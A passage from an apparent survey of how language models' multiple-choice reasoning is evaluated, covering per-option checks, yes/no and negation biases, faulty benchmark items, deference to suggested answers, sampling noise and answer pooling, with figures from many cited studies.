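The subquestions also depended very little on the passage. When Kawabata and Sugawara deleted it, InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions fell from 72.2% to 42.5%. With solved subquestions in the prompt, its accuracy on the subquestions stayed at about 70%, so a model can choose the right reason without reasoning from the passage. InstructGPT was probably matching words in the subquestion to words in the reasons. The instructions to crowdworkers made this easier by suggesting that they include some of the option's content in the reason.

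### Testing whether negation caused the gap

Subquestions about distractors often contain a negation. For example, one option is that an argument confuses probability with certainty, and its subquestion is about evidence that the argument does *not* make this mistake. Negated questions are harder for models, so their low scores might reflect the wording rather than trouble with the reasons an option is wrong.

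Kawabata and Sugawara tested this with a task they call rationale alignment. They gave InstructGPT the passage, the main question, one option and the four reasons, but not the subquestion or its negation, and had it choose the reason that belonged to the option. InstructGPT chose the right reason for 89.7% of correct options but only 31.5% of wrong options. The results changed little when they dropped the task instruction and kept only the solved examples (88.7% and 28.1%).

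Negation can't explain most of the gap. If it had been the main obstacle, removing it should have raised the score on distractors, but the score without negation was far below the 57.1% that InstructGPT got on the subquestions.

But the new task also required the model to work out that the option was wrong, whereas the subquestions had stated this. A model that mistakes a wrong option for the correct answer will tend to select a reason that supports it, and the only supportive reason available is the one for the correct answer. The 31.5% may therefore reflect both failures to reject an option and failures to explain why it is wrong. Counting how often InstructGPT chose the correct answer's reason for a wrong option would help separate the two.

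### Giving the model the reasons

Kawabata and Sugawara also added the human-written reasons to the main questions. These are InstructGPT's scores:

| Added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2% |
| Reason for the key | 91.4% |
| Reasons against the distractors | 66.0% |
| Both | 89.6% |

The reason for the key nearly reveals the answer, so the rise to 91.4% is unsurprising. With reasons against all three distractors, InstructGPT scored six points lower than with no help, although good reasons of this kind should also reveal the answer by leaving only one option. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that the model can't use such reasons and is confused by them.

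The wording of the reasons may have contributed to the confusion. The crowdworkers were told not to state that an option was correct or incorrect, so some reasons leave the reader to work that out. For example, the reason given against "valued by most people" is only that the argument doesn't mention this, and the reader has to infer that it can't be what Trisha and Jerod disagree about. A model that doesn't make such inferences gets three extra sentences about the distractors and none about the key, which could make it more likely to choose a distractor. A simple test would be to add "this option is wrong because" to each reason. If accuracy then rose well above 72.2%, that would show the model can use the reasons when it is told what they are for.

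### Why people often failed too

People got everything right on only 52.9% of the questions, which seems low for a test that is supposed to show what good reasoning looks like. Most of this is arithmetic. There are 3.18 subquestions per main question on average, and people answered 82.6% of them correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get everything right on about

$$0.915 \times 0.826^{3.18} \approx 0.50$$

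of the questions, close to the actual figure. The same calculation for InstructGPT gives 18.5%, compared with an actual 18.2%. The column for getting everything right therefore adds little to the separate accuracies, for people or for InstructGPT.

The dataset probably caused some of the human errors, because InstructGPT's wording could be clumsy. Its question for the Trisha and Jerod passage was about the evidence that their disagreement over whether the family is no longer traditional "is not valid", when it should have been about why they don't disagree on this.

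Some of the reasons are also weak. One question asks what would most weaken the argument that a company could increase its profits by holding more staff parties. One distractor is that frequent social events leave employees less time for work, and the crowdworker's reason against it is that such events can re-energise employees. That hardly refutes the option, because employees can be refreshed and still fall behind. Kawabata and Sugawara compared 50 human and model-written reasons and found five human ones that failed to justify the verdict on the option. They estimate that about 10% of the dataset has this problem. If one subquestion in ten were impossible to answer in this way, even a flawless reasoner would get everything right on only about 72% of the questions.

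The human scores could also be too high. Kawabata and Sugawara dropped 821 subquestions that an earlier group of workers couldn't answer reliably, but they didn't filter the questions by whether models could answer them. This may somewhat exaggerate the 20-point gap between people and the best model on reasons against distractors, although the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

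### Newer models

Since the RULE results, models have almost reached the maximum score on this kind of question, at least when they only have to pick an answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly on a US law school admission test from April 2025, which was after the training data of every model in the study ended. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one question. Kimi's perfect score was partly luck, since it scored 98.7% and 96.1% with two other prompts, but the five best models all scored at least 97% on a larger set of 1,037 older questions.

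High scores like these don't show whether the models could also explain what is wrong with the other options. Ku provides some evidence from a much weaker model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, on 209 questions with official explanations for all five options. The model's reasoning earned one point for each option it judged correctly and another if its reason matched the official one. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the average score was 0.89 when the final answer was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.

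A reason could earn a point only if the judgement was right, so an average of 0.89 means at least 78% of the reasons matched. Even if every reason for the key matched, at least 72% of the reasons against distractors must have matched too. That 72% is higher than any model's score on RULE's distractors, although Ku's model could write its own reasons instead of choosing among four. The model also got only a little over half of the LSAT questions right on Ku's larger set, so the 0.89 average describes the questions it found easiest.

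*MalAlgoQA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2024) is a test closer to RULE, using school questions in mathematics and reading. Each option comes with the reasoning that leads to it, and the model has to match the two. One question asks how many times larger the area of a three-inch square becomes when its sides are doubled. The wrong answer 2 comes from comparing the sides instead of the areas. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o found the reasoning behind the correct answer 95.7% of the time and behind a wrong one 66.1% of the time.

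This looks like the gap in RULE, but the task is different, because knowing how a student arrives at 2 isn't the same as knowing why 2 is wrong. The prompt may also have widened the gap. Models had to enter their reply in a field called "Correct Choice", which could lead a model to choose the reasoning for the correct answer whatever option it was given. GPT-3.5 probably misunderstood the task, since it scored 14.7% on the mathematics distractors when it reasoned first, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

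### Making models justify every option

Testers can also have models write their own reasons, so that the models can't find the right one by matching words. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop paper, required 21 models to pick an answer and explain why they judged each option right or wrong. The questions came from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, and from a set of 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the final answer counted.

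Some drop was inevitable, because adding a requirement can only lower a score. Suppose a model picks the correct answer on 80% of four-option questions and gives an acceptable justification for 95% of the options. If its errors are independent and all four justifications must be acceptable, its score falls to about 65%. So a model that explains itself well nearly all the time could still drop 15 points. A 45-point drop is harder to explain this way, unless the grading was very strict.

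Grading can also be too lenient, especially if another language model does it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice bad reasoning behind a right answer. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and introduced flaws without changing the final answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

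All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Claude Fable 5 noticed the most flaws, 83.4%, while GPT-5 noticed 51.6% and o1 noticed 25.2%. People noticed 74.5% on an easier set of problems. Models often solved the problem and checked whether their answer matched the given one, which can't reveal bad reasoning when the given answer is right. A model that grades justifications for answer options might do the same, and pass a bad reason because the verdict on the option is correct.

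Some of the flaws are debatable, though. In one solution marked as circular, a student justifies the answer with invented principles but also points out that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The student has checked the answer without deriving it, and a reasonable teacher might accept that. People were also close to chance at noticing deleted steps, perhaps because they filled in the missing steps without thinking.

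Testers may not need to ask for reasons on every question. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) examined AI systems that look for misconceptions in students' explanations, and found that 71% of the cases with a right answer and flawed reasoning came from two questions. In both, a common mistake produces the right number. Question writers can look for such coincidences in advance. They should be able to do the same for wrong options by asking whether a typical misreading would still lead a model to reject the option.

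### Questioning the explanation

A tester can also turn a model's explanation into more yes-or-no questions. If the model rejects C on the box question because "X is heavy and not red", the tester can give the model the premises in a new conversation and ask whether X is heavy. A "no" contradicts the explanation, and no one has to grade free text.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automated this for multiple-choice questions. The system breaks the question and the model's explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb phrase and an object. It then looks for statements that involve one of the answer options or link an option to a claim in the explanation. A language model turns these into yes-or-no questions, and the system records the answer that would be consistent with what the model being questioned has already written.

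In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction, another hands out flyers, and the question asks who is giving. The model wrote that the first guest was giving items but picked the second. Its explanation requires it to answer yes if asked whether donating items implies giving them, but its pick requires it to answer no if asked whether donating items is giving. The model can hardly give both answers, so these follow-up questions show that its explanation doesn't support its pick.

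Villa and colleagues tested the system on 20 explanations from Flan-UL2, and human raters scored the follow-up questions from 0 to 4. A question got full marks if it was a coherent yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The system's best version got full marks on 45.0% of its attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used only a language model.

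These percentages are 18 of 40 attempts and 23 of 60, so the difference could easily be chance. The system also failed to produce a usable question and expected answer in 30.0% of its attempts, compared with 6.7% for the language model alone. Villa and colleagues consider this a smaller problem than bad questions, because software can detect a missing question and skip it. Among the questions produced, 64% of the system's and 41% of the language model's got full marks. However, the ratings only measure question quality, and Villa and colleagues don't report how often Flan-UL2's answers contradicted its explanations.

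## When contradictory answers do not show bad reasoning

Suppose a model picks A on the box question and then, in a new conversation, says yes when asked whether C is correct. Fragile reasoning may have led it to A, but the contradiction can have other causes. The wording of the check may have pushed the model towards yes, or the model may have needed to compare C with the other options. The question may be faulty, the mention of C may have worked as a hint, or the model's answers may vary from one run to the next. A tester can investigate each possibility, usually by asking more questions.

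### The wording of the check

Song and colleagues also varied the answer words they gave GPT-3.5 in the experiments with arithmetic problems and logic puzzles described earlier. On the arithmetic problems, it accepted 75.67% of the right answers when asked to answer "True or False", but only 49.00% when asked to answer "Yes or No".

The difference nearly disappeared when the prompt also included the instruction "Solve the question first and choose". Song and colleagues added it because models tended to give their verdict before solving the problem. A model that does so can answer based on a preference for one word.

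| Form of the check | "True or False" | "Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the answer 9?" | 75.67% | 49.00% |
| The same, solving first | 80.33% | 80.00% |
| "The answer of the question is 9." | 77.00% | 62.00% |
| The same, solving first | 82.33% | 87.67% |

This comparison covers only GPT-3.5 and only right answers, so the fall in acceptance may reflect a lean towards no rather than poor arithmetic.

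The researchers also gave the solve-first instruction to four other models, using "True or False", with mixed results. Gemma 7B rejected 65.00% of wrong arithmetic answers, up from 10.00%, but accepted 77.67% of right ones, down from 98.33%. GPT-4o hardly changed on arithmetic, but on the puzzles it accepted 82.67% of right answers, up from 67.67%. Llama 3 8B got worse at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones on both kinds of problem.

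Song and colleagues graded all five models' reasoning by hand, counting it as right only if every step was right. The table compares those grades with the models' verdicts when the prompt did not tell them to solve the problem first. Each cell gives the share of right verdicts, then the share of right reasoning.

| Model | Arithmetic, right answer proposed | Arithmetic, wrong answer proposed | Puzzles, right answer proposed | Puzzles, wrong answer proposed |
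|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% / 95.0% | 97.3% / 94.0% | 67.7% / 59.3% | 97.0% / 68.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.7% / 78.0% | 96.7% / 79.3% | 16.3% / 48.7% | 92.7% / 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.7% / 76.7% | 86.3% / 77.3% | 77.3% / 74.7% | 88.0% / 57.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.3% / 57.0% | 10.0% / 45.7% | 99.3% / 30.7% | 19.0% / 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% / 53.7% | 37.0% / 49.3% | 36.3% / 26.7% | 19.3% or 45.0% / 20.3% |

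(The paper prints two different verdict scores for Llama 3.2 1B in the last column.)

GPT-3.5 accepted the right answer to only 16.3% of the puzzles, although its reasoning was right on 48.7%. So on at least 32% of the puzzles, it reasoned correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. Gemma did the same on at least 35% of the arithmetic problems where the proposed answer was wrong.

Rephrasing the puzzle check as a statement raised GPT-3.5's acceptance rate from 16.33% to 67.00%. When it was also instructed to solve the puzzle first, it accepted every right answer and rejected 96.00% of the wrong ones. But when the proposed answer was wrong, it got every step right on only 26.33% of the puzzles, so its verdicts were still not a good measure of its reasoning.

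Models can also lean towards rejecting whatever a question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two options, and another version turned the first option into a yes-or-no question. Depending on the model, they answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option.

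Braun's English results fit a tendency to reject the proposed claim, or trouble understanding "disagree", better than they fit Braun's own conclusion, a bias towards the word "no". Braun infers this bias because "no" was also common when the question began "Do you disagree", where it signals agreement. The inference is questionable because "no" stands for the first option in that version, but Braun compares its frequency with how often models had chosen the second. In English, all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen the first option 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

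### Reversing the question

A tester can check for a bias towards "yes" or "no" by also asking the reversed question, "Is C an incorrect answer?" A model that classifies C as wrong should answer "no" when asked whether C is correct and "yes" to the reversed question. If it answers "yes" to both, neither answer is good evidence of how it classifies C.

The tester has to reverse the verdict on the option rather than negate the option itself. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) explains how negation works when premises can prove a statement, disprove it or leave it open. Negating a proved statement gives a disproved one, and vice versa, but negating an open statement gives another open statement.

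The premises prove neither option C nor its negation, so the correct answer is no to both "Must it be true that every heavy box is red?" and "Must it be true that some heavy box is not red?" A tester who treated the second question as the opposite of the first would record a contradiction even though the model had answered both correctly.

Reversed questions also make the task harder because they add the kind of negation that complicated the RULE results. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on conclusions containing words such as "probably" and "must", with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible. For invalid conclusions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 87.0% of affirmative questions correctly but only 24.8% of negated ones. Its answers would therefore look contradictory for at least 62% of the invalid conclusions, even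 though it had correctly rejected them when the question was affirmative.

Small differences in how a question is negated can also change the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Its share of yes answers was 23.5% with the first wording and 84.5% with the second. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so "Is C an incorrect answer?" is safer.

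A tester can sometimes reverse a question without using negation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested fifteen frontier models on 4,834 pairs of questions about which of two things was larger or smaller. The right answer was yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, and the models reasoned step by step before answering. Their reasoning supported contradictory answers across a pair, which the paper calls unfaithfulness, at rates from almost zero to 13%. These comparisons are simpler than many exam questions, but the results suggest that reversal works better when models can reason and don't have to process a "not". For per-option checks, a tester could ask "Is C correct or incorrect?" and then swap the order of the two words.

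### When a model needs to compare the options

A more basic objection is that judging options separately is an unnatural way to take a multiple-choice test. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) makes this argument about ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science benchmark. Testers had either shown the model all the options and recorded which letter it gave the highest probability, or scored each option separately by its probability (the "cloze" method mentioned earlier). Llama 3.1 70B scored 93% with the options shown and 64% with separate scoring. Across models, the gap reached 35 points.

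Some ARC questions require comparing the options, as "Which best explains the event?" does. Borchmann's example is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" The option "puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they are a horse and an elephant. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions, and it put 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of the easier ARC questions in this category.

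The choice of method can also make progress between models look larger than it was. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann's own runs suggest that Meta switched from separate scoring to showing the options between the two releases. Separate scoring gives 57.4% and 64.2% for the two models, and showing the options gives 79.6% and 91.3%. With either method, the gain is much smaller than the 35.5 points in the published figures.

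Scoring each option separately also weakens comparisons with people, because human test-takers normally see every option. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3.1 70B scored 48% with separate scoring and 89% when it could see the options, close to the human score of 92%. Borchmann notes that researchers had used a similar gap between models and people on Social IQa to argue that models lack social common sense, though much of that gap disappears when models can see the options.

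A model can pick "puppy" from a list and reject it in a separate check without making a reasoning error, because the separate check omits the information that made "puppy" correct.

The objection is much weaker when each option can be judged on its own. Borchmann also gives an example of this kind: "Which of these items contains only a solution?" Anyone who knows what a solution is can reject a jar of pickles without seeing the other items. By the GPT-4o estimate, 69% of ARC Challenge questions are of this kind. The box question is too.

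The 35-point gap also doesn't show what would happen with yes-or-no checks. Separate scoring measures how probable an option's wording is after the question, so a familiar phrase can score well even if the model would call it wrong. Long options tend to have lower probabilities, so testers usually divide the score by the number of characters or tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) explains. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* tried three versions of the separate score on the same models, a sign that the method is still unsettled.

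A rough calculation suggests that being unable to compare options doesn't explain the whole gap. If Llama 3.1 70B guessed on the 31% of questions that need a comparison and kept its 93% accuracy on the others, it would score about 72%, but it scored 64%. The remaining eight points may come from using the probability of a phrase in place of a judgement. Yes-or-no checks avoid that problem, but they have the wording problems described above.

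The best control is to set aside comparative questions and run each remaining check twice, once with the other options hidden and once with them shown. If the model accepts C both times, a missing comparison can't be the cause of the contradiction. If it accepts C only when the others are hidden, the result is harder to interpret, because seeing A may have helped it notice that C doesn't follow or may only have made C look worse by comparison.

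### Faulty questions

Per-option scoring also assumes that the answer key is right about every option. To test that assumption, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and released the 5,700 questions as MMLU-Redux. After adjusting for the size of each subject, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error.

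| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | What a sound reasoner might do in the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | Depends on how it reads the question |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | Accept the key and a "distractor" |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | Reject the key and accept a "distractor" |
| No correct option | 0.62% | Reject every option |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | Depends on how it reads the options |

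Questions with more than one correct option are the most misleading, because a model can choose the option marked correct and then fail a check for correctly accepting another. One MMLU logic question marks "(F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C" as correct and "F ∧ L ∧ ¬C" as incorrect. Both mean "F and L and not C", so a model that understands the symbols should accept both.

Questions with more than one correct option are concentrated in a few subjects. The experts found 11 among the 100 sampled professional law questions and nine among the 100 for formal logic. Professional law is also MMLU's largest subject, with 1,534 of 14,042 questions, so it accounts for nearly four fifths of the estimated total of such questions. Virology's main problem is wrong answer keys, which account for 33 of the 57 faulty questions among the 100 sampled.

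Faults on this scale explain little of what Wang and colleagues found. GPT-4o accepted at least one distractor on at least 27% of their MMLU questions, while only about 1.5% of the benchmark's questions have several correct options. Even if every faulty question led to a failed check, that would account for only 6.5% of questions. Their selection of questions may have changed these proportions, but it probably removed some faulty ones, because a question with two correct options was kept only if the model chose the same one in all 24 orders of the options.

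Faulty questions matter more as models improve. If a strong model fails the full pattern on only 5% of MMLU questions, faulty questions could in principle explain every failure. Before treating that 5% as evidence of weak reasoning, testers should have experts judge each option separately, without seeing the model's answers. Checking only the keyed answer would miss a second correct option. Experts will sometimes disagree. Agreement about the type of error ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

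### Whether naming an option suggests it

A tester can't ask about C without mentioning it, and the mention might make the model more likely to accept it. One possible mechanism is "contextual entrainment". *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave more probability to words that had already appeared in the prompt, even when the researchers had chosen those words at random. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as

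$$\log \pi(w \mid c, q) - \log \pi(w \mid q) > 0 \quad \text{on average}$$

where q is the question, c is the text placed before it, w is a word in that text, and π is the probability that the model produces w next.

Repetition makes the words of an option more likely, but not necessarily the answer "yes". If a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", both words have appeared, so repetition alone gives "yes" no obvious advantage. The effect could still matter when a model writes out its reasoning, since wording from option C might enter the argument, but these experiments don't test that.

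Suggestions affect models' answers when they come with a source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models questions from MMLU-Pro and from a related benchmark in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The models answered each question first without and then with an added sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. The table shows how often they switched to X on questions they had first answered correctly.

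| Model | An expert chose X | Most people chose X | A source right 20% of the time chose X | A source right 90% of the time chose X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| All four | 41.1% | 12.5% | | |

These results don't carry over directly to a neutral check such as "Is C correct?", which doesn't include an expert's choice. An expert's choice is evidence, and a model that isn't sure of its own answer may be right to give that evidence some weight.

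The source that is right 20% of the time comes closest to naming an option without giving evidence for it, though on a ten-option question it would still be better than guessing. Claude and Gemma seldom switched answers with this source. Gemma switched far more often when the stated reliability was higher, as we would expect if it was treating the claim as evidence. Qwen switched at about the same rate whether the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, so the mention of an option seems to have affected its answers more than the source's stated reliability did.

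Ravikiran and Vohra ran each prompt once, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. They didn't report how often models moved to X after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest rates in the table may be ordinary variation. Qwen's rates are probably too high to be ordinary variation, because random changes would be spread over several wrong options.

The check should not say who chose the answer, because a question such as "A student says the answer is C. Is that right?" measures deference as well as judgement. Even with neutral wording, the reversed question helps detect a model that agrees with any suggestion.

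### Chance and irrelevant text

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a single answer can misrepresent what a model normally says. If a model rejects C 80% of the time, one check in five will make it look as if it accepts C. Two identical checks will disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

A contradiction between one pick and one check may mean no more than a contradiction between two runs of the same prompt. Repeating the check 20 times distinguishes a model that accepts option C on nearly every run from one that accepts it occasionally. The second model is unsure about C, which matters, but it has not settled on two incompatible answers.

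Stable benchmark scores can hide this kind of variation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, asking each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a long passage of made-up words. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points with the passage, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 6.7 points. On the tenth of questions that the passage hurt most, accuracy fell by 36.8 points.

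Some of these changes were due to chance. To estimate how much, the researchers repeatedly drew samples from the runs without the passage and compared them as if they came from different conditions. For GPT-5.4, this produced an average change of 2.1 points and an apparent loss of 10.6 points in the worst tenth. Subtracting these amounts left an average change of 4.6 points and a loss of 26.2 points in the worst tenth. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, chance accounted for nearly half of the average change (4.6 of 9.5 points). Without such a baseline, a tester could easily mistake noise for an effect of the checks.

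The remaining changes were repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs at random into two halves, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.73 between the halves. Repeating a check many times reduces random variation, but it can't remove a consistent reaction to irrelevant parts of the prompt. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a noticeable effect, and a per-option check differs from the original question by more than that.

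On MMLU-Pro, answer changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. A question that was unstable for one model was often stable for another, so testers can't deal with this instability by dropping a standard list of questions. Ambiguous questions were no more affected than clear ones. A better control is to repeat the ordinary multiple-choice question with irrelevant text added. If the model's pick changes about as often as the option-by-option checks contradict it, the contradictions may be weak evidence about how the model judges the wrong options in particular.

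A wrong yes to C would normally suggest that the model reads "every red box is heavy" as "every heavy box is red". If the answer depends on a few meaningless words, the model is unreliable, but its wrong yes doesn't show that it misreads the sentence this way.

Reasoning before answering made models more stable. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its chance-corrected average change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 also improved sharply with a little reasoning, though raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce its worst losses. At high effort, it made almost no calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Per-option checks are meant to find those last two kinds of error, so letting a model reason should remove more of the distracting failures than the informative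 ones.

### Controls

A contradiction that persists through all of these controls is much better evidence of a misunderstanding than a single wrong "yes". However, running all the controls requires 320 checks per question if there are four options, two directions of questioning, two ways of displaying the options and 20 repetitions.

Testers can save money by running each check once at first, but repeating only the failures would make the final score too high. It would correct the results of models that failed by bad luck, but not those of models that passed by good luck. Testers can adjust for this by also repeating a random sample of the passes.

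| Control | What the tester does | What it helps to rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed question | Also asks "Is this option incorrect?" | A lean towards yes or no, or agreement with any suggestion | Models may misread the negation |
| Repeated sampling | Runs each pick and check about 20 times | Chance differences between runs | Consistent reactions to irrelevant text remain |
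| Audited items | Has experts judge every option | Wrong keys and defensible distractors | Experts sometimes disagree |
| Options shown and hidden | Runs each check both ways | Failures caused by a lost comparison | A model may reject an option only because another looks better |
| Reasoning allowed | Tells the model to solve the question before its verdict | Snap verdicts and some instability | Some models get worse, and a right verdict can follow wrong reasoning |

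## How much of a multiple-choice score comes from elimination

Per-option checks test each option separately without changing the list. Other tests change the list by adding options, removing the correct answer or dropping the options altogether, and then measure how far the score falls. These tests are better than per-option checks at exposing when a model relies on elimination. On the box question, for example, a model might pick A only because B, C and D looked worse.

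### Pooling the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* proposes answer pooling. The tester combines all the options from several questions about the same passage into one shuffled list and asks the model to match each question with its answer, using each option at most once. Suppose one question asks why Mara missed the ferry and another asks why her brother was angry. In the ordinary format, a model that has understood little of the story can answer the first question by eliminating three weak options and picking the fourth. In the pool, it also has to reject "she had lied about the money", which is true in the story but explains the brother's anger.

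If a group has N questions and the pool has M options, a random assignment gets every question right with probability

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

Five four-option questions make a pool of 20 options, so the chance of guessing all five answers from the pool is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Guessing each answer from its own four options succeeds on all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 9.8 × 10⁻⁴. The real difference is smaller, because a model can often tell which options belong to which question. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time. A guesser who could match every option to its question would have the same 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ chance as without pooling.

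A model that recognises the right answer should still recognise it in a longer list, provided nothing else in the list also answers the question. The researchers therefore call the accuracy a model loses to pooling its elimination credit. They tested eighteen models across eight benchmarks, and pooling lowered accuracy in every case. These are some of the QuALITY results:

| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit | Unrelated pool |
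|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 0.03 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 0.09 | 93.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.8% | 66.9% | 0.14 | 89.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.6% | 56.2% | 0.20 | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 0.15 | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 0.24 | 76.1% |

The credit is 0.03 for the strongest model and 0.24 for the weakest. The researchers conclude that strong models mostly recognise their answers while weaker ones get credit for elimination. The models differ less when the change is measured as a ratio of errors. Pooling raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rate from 4.5% to 7.7% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 29.6% to 53.3%, so they made about 1.7 and 1.8 times as many errors, respectively. For all eleven models tested on QuALITY, the factor was between 1.5 and 1.9. The strongest model lost little accuracy partly because it made few errors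 before pooling.

Yes-bias can't distort pooling because the model never has to answer yes or no. But pooling can't identify the wrong options a model accepts as correct. The flawed model from the box example, which accepts both A and C, would keep its full score in a pool as long as it preferred A.

### Whether all of the loss is elimination

A pooled prompt is longer than an ordinary question and asks for several answers at once, which might lower accuracy by itself. The last column of the table shows a control for this, in which the researchers kept the questions, right answers and pool size but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group. All eleven models then did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

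This shows that models can handle the format, but it doesn't rule out that the format lowers their scores. The unrelated pool also removes the hard distractors, so the gain from easier options could hide a loss from the longer prompt. A better control would put the same five questions in one prompt and list each question's four options beneath it.

Two other results suggest that something besides elimination is involved. At most 18% of Qwen2.5 7B's picks on QuALITY fell outside the question's own options, but its accuracy dropped by almost 24 points, so on at least 5% of questions it must have switched from the right answer to a distractor it had already seen in the ordinary version. On RACE, the researchers also pooled questions about different passages. Options about another passage should be easy to rule out, but five models recovered only a third of their average loss. Having several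 passages in the prompt may also have lowered their accuracy.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, lost only 3.2 points, and ambiguous questions could explain the whole loss. Screening models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions because another option in the pool also seemed to answer them. Shuffling the questions into new groups could also move scores by up to three points.

A longer list also makes the task harder for a model that never eliminates anything. Suppose a model gives each option a noisy score and picks the highest, as in signal detection theory. With more distractors, one is more likely to get a high score by luck. If such a model scores 70% with four options, it should score about 38% with 20 equally tempting ones. Qwen2.5 7B scored 47%, so noisy judgement alone could account for its whole loss. "Elimination credit" is therefore best read as the benefit of having few distractors,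 whether or not the model eliminated any.

The same calculation helps interpret a related test in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026), which asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error. When the number of options rose from four to 100, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 85.7% on the harder version of the task. The calculation predicts about 87% if the model's ability to tell good sentences from bad stays the same, so we learn almost nothing new about the model from this fall. EXAONE 4.0 32B fell from 81.2% to 14.0%, well below the predicted 31% or so. It had started to favour the top of the list, choosing one of the first ten sentences 31 percentage points more often than the error appeared there.

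All the pooling results come from models that answered directly, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. A model that reasons could compare each option with the passage before answering, so the credit might shrink. The credit might instead grow if reasoning makes a model better at using a short list.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* provides some evidence for the second possibility. The study, which appeared in 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and presented the questions in five main ways:

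- the options without the question
- the question with its options, followed by reasoning
- the question without options, for a free-text answer
- the question alone for reasoning, followed by the options
- versions with "none of the above" in place of one option

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning than when they had no options. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, since it got 77.3% right without options. Reasoning models generally gained more, and nearly every model gained more than random guessing would add.

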